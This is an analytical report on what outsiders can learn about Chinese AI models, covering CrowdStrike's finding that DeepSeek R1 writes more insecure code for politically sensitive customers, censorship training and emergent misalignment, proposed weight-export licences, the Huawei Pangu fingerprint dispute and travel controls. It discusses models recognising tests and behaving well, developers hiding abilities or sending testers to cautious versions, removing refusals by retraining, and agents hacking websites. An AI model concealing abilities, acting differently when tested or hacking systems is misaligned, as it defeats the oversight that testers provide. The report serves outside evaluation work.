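*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reported that political training may affect work unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike ran R1's weights directly, without DeepSeek's servers, and gave the model 50 programming tasks. It varied the description of the customer, for example a bank, a company in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. It used 121 descriptions and ran each task five times with each one, collecting 30,250 responses per model.

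Without any such description, 19% of R1's code had security flaws. Lawfare reports a rate of 16% for a Western open-weight model. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole task in its reasoning.

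CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write bad code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this association affected the code it wrote. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for such side effects, in which training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others.

A small experiment by Naseh and colleagues makes it plausible that training a model to censor has side effects. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then censored its answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor other political subjects and to skip its reasoning on some science questions, though its benchmark scores hardly changed. The experiment did not measure code security.

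Chance may explain part of CrowdStrike's headline figure of 27.2%. Each description produced 250 responses, so that rate means 68 flawed responses, compared with 47 or 48 at the normal rate. If the descriptions had no effect, the highest of the 121 results would still typically be about 25%. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several descriptions, including those that mention Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong. These effects are better evidence than the single highest figure, but CrowdStrike does not describe correcting for the number of descriptions it tested.

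The scoring could also have introduced a bias. Another language model judged the code and agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sampled responses. If the code included the customer's description, for instance in a comment, the judge's own associations could have affected the scores. Unusual customers might also distract a model whether or not they are sensitive in China. CrowdStrike included the Islamic State, which would be a useful comparison, but does not give that result separately.

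A smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, also casts doubt on CrowdStrike's explanation. CrowdStrike says that the effect on code was often stronger in this model, yet Naseh and colleagues found that the model censored only 0.15% of the questions that R1 censored. If political training caused the insecure code, the smaller model picked up this side effect with almost none of the censorship. That is possible, but it is a reason to look for other causes.

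Even if the cause is something else, a company that uses R1 to write software should test it with prompts that describe the company's real customers. A standard programming benchmark would not include the words that CrowdStrike found to affect R1's code.

### Refusals by US models

US developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and some of those refusals are political. Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models, from DeepSeek and five US companies, with requests sent from Australia. On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticise leaders of countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests to criticise leaders of freer countries. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests.

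In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the US models were also more cautious about China than about other places. The Chinese models refused much more often, and their developers are legally required to restrict political content. But a model's refusal to criticise Xi does not by itself show that the Chinese state caused the refusal.

### How much the training data explains

Censored training data affects US models too. When Waight and Yang's team asked the same political questions in two languages, Claude Opus's Chinese answer was the more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88% of the time, and GPT-4o's was 84% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues compared how models responded in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to Lantern, all seven US models they tested showed signs of censorship bias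 in simplified characters.

Pan and Xu examined whether training data could explain their results. If it did, they reasoned, a model's refusals should depend mainly on the language of the question. Every model refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and US models. The gap between Chinese and US models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that neither weaker technology nor a general difference in data was the main cause. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that regulation caused the remaining difference.

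DeepSeek's R1 and V3 share the same pre-trained base, yet V3 censored only 13% of the 10,030 questions that R1 censored. Their shared pre-training data cannot explain the difference, so most of R1's censorship probably came from later training. Testing V3 only on questions that R1 censored exaggerates the gap, and Naseh and colleagues accessed V3 through Microsoft's cloud service, which may have affected its answers.

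### Censorship and danger

Assessors need to test for political censorship and weak safeguards against misuse separately, because a censored model is not necessarily dangerous. A developer could train a model to evade questions about Tiananmen and also train it well to refuse help with weapons, while a model that discusses Tiananmen freely could have weak safeguards.

Political censorship shows that a developer can make a model hide information while its ordinary test scores stay high, and the Taiwan experiment suggests that this takes very little training. None of these studies found a Chinese developer using the technique to hide a dangerous ability. The technique is not specific to politics or China, so assessors have the same reason to check US models for concealed abilities.

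## China's proposed export licences for model weights

Outsiders can test Chinese models on their own machines only because Chinese companies publish the weights, and the government now wants some control over that decision. On 16 October 2026, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement 48, 2026), China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

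The proposal does not appear to have become law by early December. Two days after the comment period ended, Ding and Anderson still called it a draft in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also called it a draft in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December.

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, and this applies to exports that had begun but not finished. They must register if they sell the technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or pass control of it to a foreign owner. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that registration is not a licence. ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier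 revision of the catalogue with an interim system like this, and thinks officials are collecting data to help decide what to license.

### Which models would need a licence

The ministries propose to ban exports of six of the AI technologies and to require a licence for the other 17. The banned group includes AI tools that write and disguise malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The entry that matters most to outside testers is in the licensed group and covers the core technology of large models: weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture and methods of speeding up training. A model comes under this entry if it meets any one of three conditions:

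- **Computing:** the developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- **Size:** it has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- **Rank:** it is in the global top ten for overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety, training efficiency or a similar measure.

No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 was thought to meet the first condition. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of the threshold. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would need about four and a half years to reach the threshold at 35% of their maximum 16-bit speed.

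New US restrictions may keep Chinese developers below this threshold for longer. A rule that took effect on 19 November limits their use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the rule could delay the next flagship models from Z.ai and Moonshot.

Several models already meet the size condition. ChinaTalk lists four: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Size and computing can differ greatly because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Going by its name, the last of the four has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time. To reach 10^26 FLOP, Alibaba would have had to train it on:

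10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion tokens

That is about 12 times as much text as DeepSeek used for V3. A rule based only on computing would therefore not cover most of China's largest models.

A developer could avoid the size condition by building a slightly smaller model. LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Trivium China (2026). But Chinese models are growing, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

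The rank condition is the hardest to apply. The ministries did not name a ranking body, and rankings often differ. The law firm Akin notes in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that a model's rank counts at the time of export, so a developer might need a licence for a model in March but not in June, if rival models have overtaken it by then. A cheap model of modest ability could also qualify if it is heavily used.

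Because safety is one of the measures, a developer that publishes an excellent safety score could bring its own model under the licensing rule. This would give Chinese developers, who already publish few safety results, another reason not to publish them. The drafters probably did not intend this incentive, and it would be weak if licences were easy to get.

#### Why press accounts differ

According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the rule would cover models that were trained on "important data" and either have 2 trillion parameters or rank in the top ten. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. On this reading, Kimi K3 would need a licence only if Moonshot had trained it on such data.

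ChinaTalk and the two law firms, which analysed the draft in detail, instead treat important data as a separate entry with no minimum size or rank, so Kimi K3's size alone would be enough. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists the conditions separately. The lawyers' reading is more reliable because it follows the structure of the draft.

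According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a model can fall outside the entry on data if important data make up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets several other conditions. If officials measured the share in tokens, a model trained on as much text as V3 could have up to 14.8 billion tokens of important data in its training set. Outsiders could not check the share, because Chinese developers rarely publish their training data.

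### The exemptions

The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. *如何炼成全球参数最大开源模型* (2026), an article in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. The controls would therefore not apply to the weights, even though the model is large enough to be covered, but they would apply to any training code that Moonshot has kept private. ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

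This exclusion does not obviously cover the release of a new model, because the model is not yet public when its developer decides to release it. The ministry proposes a simplified procedure for open-source releases. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that open-source AI exports would qualify for automatic licences, which would be approved almost as soon as the company files. The same procedure would cover some other cases, including data centres that Chinese companies run abroad and joint research that uses foreign resources.

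Automatic licences would apply only to technologies in the licensed group. If officials decided that a model strong at hacking came under the ban on malicious-code tools, its developer could not use the simplified procedure. The ministry has not published all the details of this procedure, and officials could narrow it in the final version.

Access through an API, website or app would not need an export licence, because the weights stay with the developer. Installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, although a Chinese company using its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence. A US cloud company would probably have to wait for its Chinese partner to get an ordinary licence before hosting a covered model with unpublished weights.

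#### Releases since October

So far the interim system has not stopped open releases. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world. If that is right, it is at least as large as Kimi K3 and therefore above the 2-trillion threshold.

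Some companies have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber abilities before release and that Tencent did the same with Hy4. Alibaba launched its newest flagship without releasing its weights. It also had a commercial reason to withhold them, because it sells access to the model by subscription, so the timing is weak evidence that the proposal caused the decision.

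The reduced abilities make test results harder to interpret. If Kimi K3.1 Pro scores lower than expected on hacking tasks, the score measures only the version Moonshot chose to release, and the company may have a stronger one in-house. A tester who has the weights can retrain the model on hacking tasks and see how quickly the ability returns. A fast recovery would suggest that Moonshot had suppressed the ability rather than removed it.

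### The ministry's reasons and other explanations

The ministry's main stated reason is to prevent misuse. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson said that some of these technologies could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, and would threaten security if non-state actors or malicious entities acquired them. The spokesperson said the controls would also help keep AI under human control.

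Preventing misuse explains the ban on malicious-code tools better than it explains the rule for large models. A model with 1 trillion parameters can be better at hacking than one with 2 trillion. Malicious groups can also get a model most easily when its weights are published, yet the ministry offers open releases its fastest procedure. A government worried mainly about misuse would probably review those releases most carefully.

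ChinaTalk sees the rule for large models mainly as protection for intellectual property. This explains why the draft covers source code and training methods, which companies seldom publish, as well as the design of AI chips and memory. It also explains the duty to register when a Chinese technology comes under foreign control. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. Under the proposed rule, officials could block a similar sale by refusing an export licence.

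A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, describes the listed technologies as strategic assets and the controls as a counterweight to US limits on chips. The ministry says the measures are not aimed at any country.

These motives can coexist, and ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security. What matters most to outside testers is which motive guides licensing decisions. An official worried about misuse might welcome a foreign safety test of a model, while one protecting trade secrets would have reason to refuse it.

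### What each outcome would do to outside testing

If companies can still release weights freely, or if automatic licences work as the ministry describes, testers will be able to download new models and test them as CAISI and other institutes have done.

Slower licensing would inflate estimates of China's lag. CAISI measures the lag from a model's release date, and it put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind US models. If DeepSeek had waited two more months for a licence to release it, CAISI would have measured a lag of about ten months. The error would be more serious if officials could refuse licences. If they held back the models that were best at hacking, foreigners would test only the weaker ones and underestimate Chinese cyber abilities.

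Testers would lose most if companies offered new models only through an API.

| What a tester wants to know | With downloaded weights | Through an API only |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do once someone removes its refusals | Retrain it and test it again | Possible only if the developer offers retraining, and within its limits |
| Whether the model recognises that it is in a test | Look for signs in its internal activity | Judge from its answers and any reasoning the developer shows |
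| Whether a refusal comes from training or from a filter | Run the model without the filter | Infer the cause from patterns in the blocking |
| How large the model is, and traces of the chips used | Examine the weights | Rely on the developer |
| Whether a later test uses the same model | Keep the same files | Rely on the developer's version name, or compare answers |

If testers could not retrain a model, they would find it hard to tell whether it lacks a dangerous ability or only refuses to use it. They could still try jailbreaks through the API, but the developer might block their account after the first few attempts.

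Researchers examine a model's internal activity by recording the numbers it calculates as it processes a question. They can then look for patterns that appear when the model gives a false answer or treats a situation as a test. An API normally returns only text, so an outsider who relies on it might never find out that a model behaved well because it had recognised a test.

A tester also needs to know that the tested model is the one people use. Two laboratories with downloaded weights can confirm within minutes that their files are identical. Over an API, a developer could update the model without notice or send a known tester's questions to a more cautious version. Repeating the test would reveal only large changes. A drop from 80% on 1,000 questions in May to 77% on 1,000 similar questions in June could easily be chance.

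Even downloaded weights may differ from the version on the developer's website, so outsiders learn most when they can test both.

API-only access would also make some tests harder to run. To test a closed Chinese model, CAISI would have to send its private questions about biological weapons to the developer's servers or leave them out.

#### Closed models in the United States

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of the most capable US models, and Anthropic has given only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, they would be doing the same as their main competitors, and that alone would not suggest that they had something to hide. Stopping would also make misuse harder, since attackers could no longer download new models and remove their safeguards.

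But outsiders can learn about closed US models from the developers' safety reports and, in some cases, from tests by government institutes before launch. If they lost access to the weights of Chinese models, they would lose their best source of evidence about those models and have little to replace it.

A Chinese developer could make up part of the loss by giving foreign institutes special access. Under the draft, sending a covered model's unpublished weights to an institute in London would probably count as an export and need a licence. Letting the institute's staff work with the model on a server in China might not, but the staff would depend on a computer the developer controls.

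## Employees and visitors as sources: the Huawei Pangu dispute and travel controls

Employees often know things about a model that outsiders can't learn from its weights or from official records, such as which tests it failed or whether its developer started from someone else's model. In July 2025 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, accused colleagues of passing off other developers' models as Huawei's own. A statistical analysis of one of the models had appeared days earlier, so outsiders could compare the accusation with its results.

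### The claim about Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub, claiming that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

Huawei's AI research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied this the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also called it the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips.

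The dispute matters outside China because of the statement about chips. A good model trained from scratch on Ascend would suggest that Huawei can train such models without restricted US chips. If Huawei started from Qwen, the model is weaker evidence of this, because Alibaba had already done much of the training.

Even then, the Ascend chips might have done a large amount of computation. Huawei says it trained the model on 13 trillion tokens, and the model uses 16 billion parameters for each token. By the usual formula, that takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a third of what DeepSeek's V3 needed. HonestAGI accepted Huawei's token count, so its account also implies that Ascend chips completed a large training run. But the count comes from Huawei, and if Huawei lied about the model's origin, it might also have lied about how long it trained the model.

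### How the fingerprint works

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the HonestAGI paper, compared the attention weights of the two models. A language model processes text in layers, and the attention part of each layer controls how much each token draws on the others. It uses four large tables of weights, called the query, key, value and output matrices. The method has four steps:

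1. Take one type of matrix, such as the query matrix, from every layer of a model.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which measures how widely they are spread around their average.
3. List the results in order of layer. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so its list has 48 numbers.
4. Calculate the correlation between this list and the same list for another model. If the models have different numbers of layers, stretch the shorter list by interpolation first.

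A correlation of 1 means that the spread rises and falls in exactly the same pattern from layer to layer, and a correlation near 0 means that the patterns are unrelated. These invented models have only four layers:

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.031 | |
| B | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.99 |
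| D | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.024 | −0.04 |

Every number for B is twice the number for A, so their correlation is 1. This is useful because someone who copied a model could easily rescale its weights. C resembles A only in that its spread grows with depth, yet their correlation is 0.99. Comparing 48 layers leaves more room for differences than comparing four, but a trend that many models share would still raise the correlation between unrelated ones.

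Yoon and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.927 between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B: 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

The paper lists six names but no university or employer. The GitHub author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese business site TMTPost. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found a copy in an internet archive. None of this affects the correlations, because anyone can download both models and repeat the calculation.

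### Descent and other explanations

If Huawei derived Pangu from Qwen, that would explain the correlation well. A developer can turn an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model by "upcycling" it, which means copying parts of the model to make several experts and then training further. This process can leave the attention weights largely unchanged.

The main alternative explanation is that the models share a design. Two companies may get similar patterns without sharing any weights if their models have the same number and size of layers, set their starting weights at random in the same way and use similar training settings. The method can't easily separate the two explanations because it reduces each matrix to a single number, and a query matrix in Qwen2.5-14B has about 26 million weights.

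The published code fits both explanations. zhangxinyue reports that it contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Noah's Ark Lab said it had used open-source code according to the relevant standards. The notice shows that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but a company can reuse another developer's code without reusing its weights. The shared code also makes it more likely that Huawei copied the design of Alibaba's model, which could itself have raised the correlation.

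#### The missing comparisons

Whether 0.927 is unusual depends on how often unrelated models of similar design score as high, and Yoon and colleagues provide little evidence on this. Their main list covers very few developers. Of its 14 models, nine came from Alibaba, three from the Llama family, and the other two were Pangu and one more model. Correlations between Qwen models reached 0.9. If neither model in that pair descended from the other, separately trained models can come close to the Pangu result.

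A better test would compare many models that different companies had trained from scratch with the same depth and width as Qwen2.5-14B. If ten independent, unrelated pairs all scored below 0.9, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 such pairs with no false alarm. The tester could also subtract the average pattern across all models before comparing them, so that only each model's peculiarities counted.

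The paper's evidence is stronger for models with a known parent. Nvidia made one of its models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and the two have nearly identical patterns. Alibaba upcycled a small Qwen model into a mixture-of-experts model, and the patterns stayed very similar. But fine-tuning usually involves far less training than the 13 trillion tokens Huawei claimed for Pangu. Yoon and colleagues argue that their fingerprint survives that much training because it survived in Pangu, but this is circular because it assumes that Pangu descended from Qwen.

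Yoon and colleagues also compared the feed-forward weights, which make up most of the rest of each layer. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B again looked alike, while Qwen2.5-14B and a larger mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba did not. This result is harder to dismiss because Pangu is also a mixture-of-experts model, so one might have expected it to differ from Qwen2.5-14B in the same way. But the result still rests on a single comparison pair. Pangu also splits text into tokens differently from Qwen, which is some evidence that it was not derived from Qwen. Yoon and colleagues could only guess that Huawei had replaced the weights for the tokens that did not match.

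Other methods use more of the information in the weights. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) cites two of them, AWM and REEF, along with the HonestAGI paper. AWM compares the weight matrices, and REEF compares the internal representations that models form as they process text. Will DePue's search for traces of a model's starting numbers, which linked DeepSeek's V4 to Blackwell chips, suggests another test. If Pangu descended from Qwen, both should carry traces of the same starting numbers, provided the traces survived Huawei's further training.

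Huawei has the evidence that could best settle the dispute. Developers save copies of a model during training, and the earliest copies of a model trained from scratch look almost random. If a neutral expert examined Huawei's first few copies and found Qwen's pattern already there, Huawei's denial would be false. If the pattern emerged only gradually, HonestAGI would almost certainly be wrong.

Without such an inspection, it remains unclear whether Pangu was derived from another model. The correlation and the code notice justify suspicion, but they do not support the paper's further claim that Huawei's engineers probably knew of misconduct.

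### What the anonymous employee added

By 7 July the press was also reporting on a long text on GitHub whose author claimed to belong to the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab. According to FeedBagel's *Huawei Accused of Cloning and Renaming Qwen and DeepSeek Models*, the author alleged that another team at Huawei had renamed Qwen and DeepSeek models and presented them as original work. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* adds that the alleged motive was to catch up with rivals.

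A comparison of weights may show that two models are related, but it can't show who decided to reuse a model, whether managers knew, or whether the company did it more than once. The author also widened the accusation from one model to several, and to include DeepSeek's work as well as Alibaba's. Outsiders could test these added claims if Huawei published the weights of the models concerned.

However, the account only weakly confirms the HonestAGI paper. It appeared after the paper, so its author could have read the claim first and repeated it. The author might be someone outside Huawei who knows Chinese AI well, or an employee with a grudge against the rival team. It is also unclear whether the author was still an employee. FeedBagel's translation opens by presenting the author as a current member of the team, while ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) summarises a Chinese press report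 about a former employee.

An anonymous source is much more useful when a journalist knows who the person is, because the journalist can check a staff card, ask for documents and talk to colleagues before publishing without the name. The Pangu author posted directly to the public, so readers could judge the story only by its details. Some of the press also had an interest in the dispute, and the South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* disclosed that the newspaper is owned by Alibaba, the alleged victim.

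### What an employee risks by speaking

A published whistleblowing policy names who will receive reports and forbids managers to punish employees for making them. Outsiders could also use the policy to ask how many reports a company had received and what it had done about them. A company can promise not to retaliate, but it can't protect an employee from the police or the border authorities, which is why some proposals for international agreements on AI include protected reporting.

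Employees of AI companies everywhere sign confidentiality agreements, and some US staff must also follow export-control rules when they talk to foreigners. In China, the law on state secrets adds another risk. The news site Huanqiu carried a warning from the state security authorities about an employee surnamed Gao. Officers stopped him as he tried to take a classified document abroad on a work trip. He needed the document for the job but had not obtained the permit, and his employer gave him a formal demerit.

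The penalty was mild, and a private company's test logs would not normally be classified. But when the same models serve government customers, an employee who knows about a failure may not know whether officials would treat the details as secret, and so has a strong reason not to disclose them.

#### Approval for foreign travel

Employees can speak more freely abroad, but many of the best informed now need permission to go there. The restrictions have tightened in stages:

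- **2025:** the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to The Wall Street Journal. Some engineers also had to report their travel plans, usually without needing approval.
- **May 2026:** Bloomberg reported that selected staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any foreign trip.
- **September 2026:** Bloomberg reported that the requirement now covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips.

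China has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives at state firms, and it now applies similar rules to private companies. Officials choose people by their importance to the country rather than by rank or employer, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, the Straits Times article that carried the May report. A junior researcher with rare knowledge could therefore be restricted when a senior manager is not.

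Both reports rely on unnamed sources, who did not know how many staff were affected. Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* says that officials had told several people to get approval for family travel in advance, and that it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone already restricted. The industry ministry did not respond to questions. The rule requires approval rather than banning travel, and officials may approve most trips.

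Extending the travel controls to families makes it harder for executives to settle abroad and speak openly. An executive who wanted to do so would first have to get the family out, and each application to travel would alert the authorities. An executive who left alone would have to worry about relatives still in China.

Officials apparently designed the controls to stop technology from leaking, especially after Meta's attempt to buy Manus. They had already barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country while the deal was under investigation, according to the Financial Times. But the people who understand a company's most valuable methods are mostly the same people who know about its failed tests and accidents, so controls meant to protect the methods also restrict information about the failures and accidents.

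#### The exit rules of July 2026

The travel approvals reported by Bloomberg do not appear in any published rule. The State Council, China's cabinet, published a separate regulation on leaving and entering the country on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. The official Chinese text has 19 articles, three of which matter most to a potential witness:

| Article | What it allows |
|---|---|
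| 3 | Immigration officials who are checking a traveller's identity and reason for travel may demand documents and electronic data |
| 4 | The commerce ministry and other central departments may bar a citizen from leaving if the person has broken export-control or technology-export rules and may have endangered industrial or technological security |
| 6 | The authorities must normally give a barred person the reasons and the means of appeal in writing, but may say nothing if notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation |

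Article 4 also covers people punished for illegal border crossing and people who commit offences abroad that harm national security. Exit bans in those cases last six months to three years, but the paragraph on technology sets no time limit.

*In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm's commentary, says the regulation creates no general system of exit approval. It says officials may bar someone from leaving only for a violation, not merely for having a certain job or employer. The National Immigration Administration likewise told the state-run Global Times that the rules would not restrict normal activities (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*).

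Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, is more worried about Article 6. He argues in UDN's *陸出境管理新規9月上路* (2026) that people who don't know about a ban have no realistic chance to challenge it in court. He also says the regulation confirms old reports that China had stopped AI researchers and entrepreneurs from leaving. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the regulation doesn't show what officials did before they had this power.

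The law firm is right that most travellers have little to fear from Article 4, but its reassurance is weaker for AI engineers. Violations depend on the technology-export rules, and the ministries have proposed adding the core technology of large models to them. If they do, an engineer who explained an unpublished training method to a foreign safety researcher might worry that officials would call it an unlicensed export, and might learn of an exit ban only at the airport.

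Despite these pressures, some insiders still talk to foreign journalists, as Bloomberg's sources for the travel restrictions did. Insiders seem most willing to pass on a few facts to a reporter who will protect them, so outsiders get scattered details and few full accounts.

### The visits of May 2026

Foreigners can visit Chinese engineers who cannot easily travel. In May 2026 a group of British and US writers and researchers spent nine days visiting Chinese AI and robotics companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud. Lingua Sinica published an account by one member, who warned that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression.

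The hosts were fairly open about their aims. The Beijing News quoted an unnamed source as saying that the trip was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. The source hoped that companies such as Apple and Walmart would notice the models and adopt them. The source also thought the Chinese engineers had more practical experience than their visitors.

The visitors' most believable findings are the ones that did not serve this purpose. Technicians admitted building their models with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, although Anthropic's service is blocked in China. Writing software with a rival's tool is not distillation, so this does not confirm the allegations against DeepSeek. Others judged new models by foreign rankings because they considered Chinese benchmarks unreliable. Neither admission was good publicity, since state media celebrate Chinese innovation.

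Staff at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence, since the company had too little computing power to build one. A developer at another company said the hardest part of training agents was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety rules, based partly on the work of METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models.

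Technicians had already been dealing with unruly agents for months when the CAC and other bodies issued their policy on the subject after the trip. An outsider who relied on official documents would have concluded that Chinese developers began to take the problem seriously later than they did.

#### Questions nobody asked

The visitors learned much less about the state. Many meetings were in conference rooms, where the guests felt like foreign dignitaries and did not raise sensitive questions, such as how closely the CAC supervises the companies. The only remark about this came in a late-night conversation, and the visitor who heard it could not confirm it.

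One exchange shows how the setting affected the answers. A well-known Chinese policy expert told the group that safety researchers were concerned because any individual could now advance a frontier model, which only companies could do before. The visitor asked whether the expert was worried about open-source AI. After a short pause, the expert said no and added that open source helps developing countries, which is also the official position. The expert may have believed both statements, but a listener in the room could not tell whether the expert was being sincere or cautious, and asking again would have been rude.

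The group usually met only a few people at each company, whom the hosts had presumably chosen, and the visitor could not tell whether they were typical. A visitor who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to write politely, though this one reported the unflattering remarks anyway. Nothing in the account suggests that the group saw test logs or incident records, which a company has no reason to show guests.

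Members of the group could fairly reply that they had not come as inspectors. Technicians were eager to exchange knowledge, especially with Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who write about open models for the newsletter Interconnects, and several stayed in touch through social media. Z.ai and Moonshot hosted the group over pizza and fried fish. One Moonshot researcher said that without open source "no-one knows who we are". That is a plainer and more convincing reason for publishing weights than the one visitors heard from non-technical staff, who talked of a gift to humanity.

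The reply is sound for technical subjects. Engineers can discuss published methods at little risk, and a visitor who knows the field will notice if an answer makes no sense. The contacts may also help later, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a Chinese model will know whom to write to. These contacts would be much less useful after an accident, because the engineers who knew the most about it would also face the greatest risk in answering.

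## Whether an AI accident in China would become public

Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but they don't have to tell the public. If an AI agent in China damaged another company's systems, outsiders would probably hear of it only if someone chose to tell them or the agent left traces abroad. Very few such accidents are known, so some of the evidence about how Chinese companies and officials would handle one comes from a related subject, the flaws that AI models find in other people's software.

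### Z.ai's list of software flaws

On 14 August 2026, the day it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai started a public list of security flaws that its models had helped find. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the total as 2,436. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run, and in widely used VMware and Apache software.

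Outsiders could check almost none of the flaws. Four days after the launch, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and kept the other 2,383 (98%) under embargo, according to *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* by the IT firm noze. Such embargoes are normal. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and withholds the details until the maker has fixed it.

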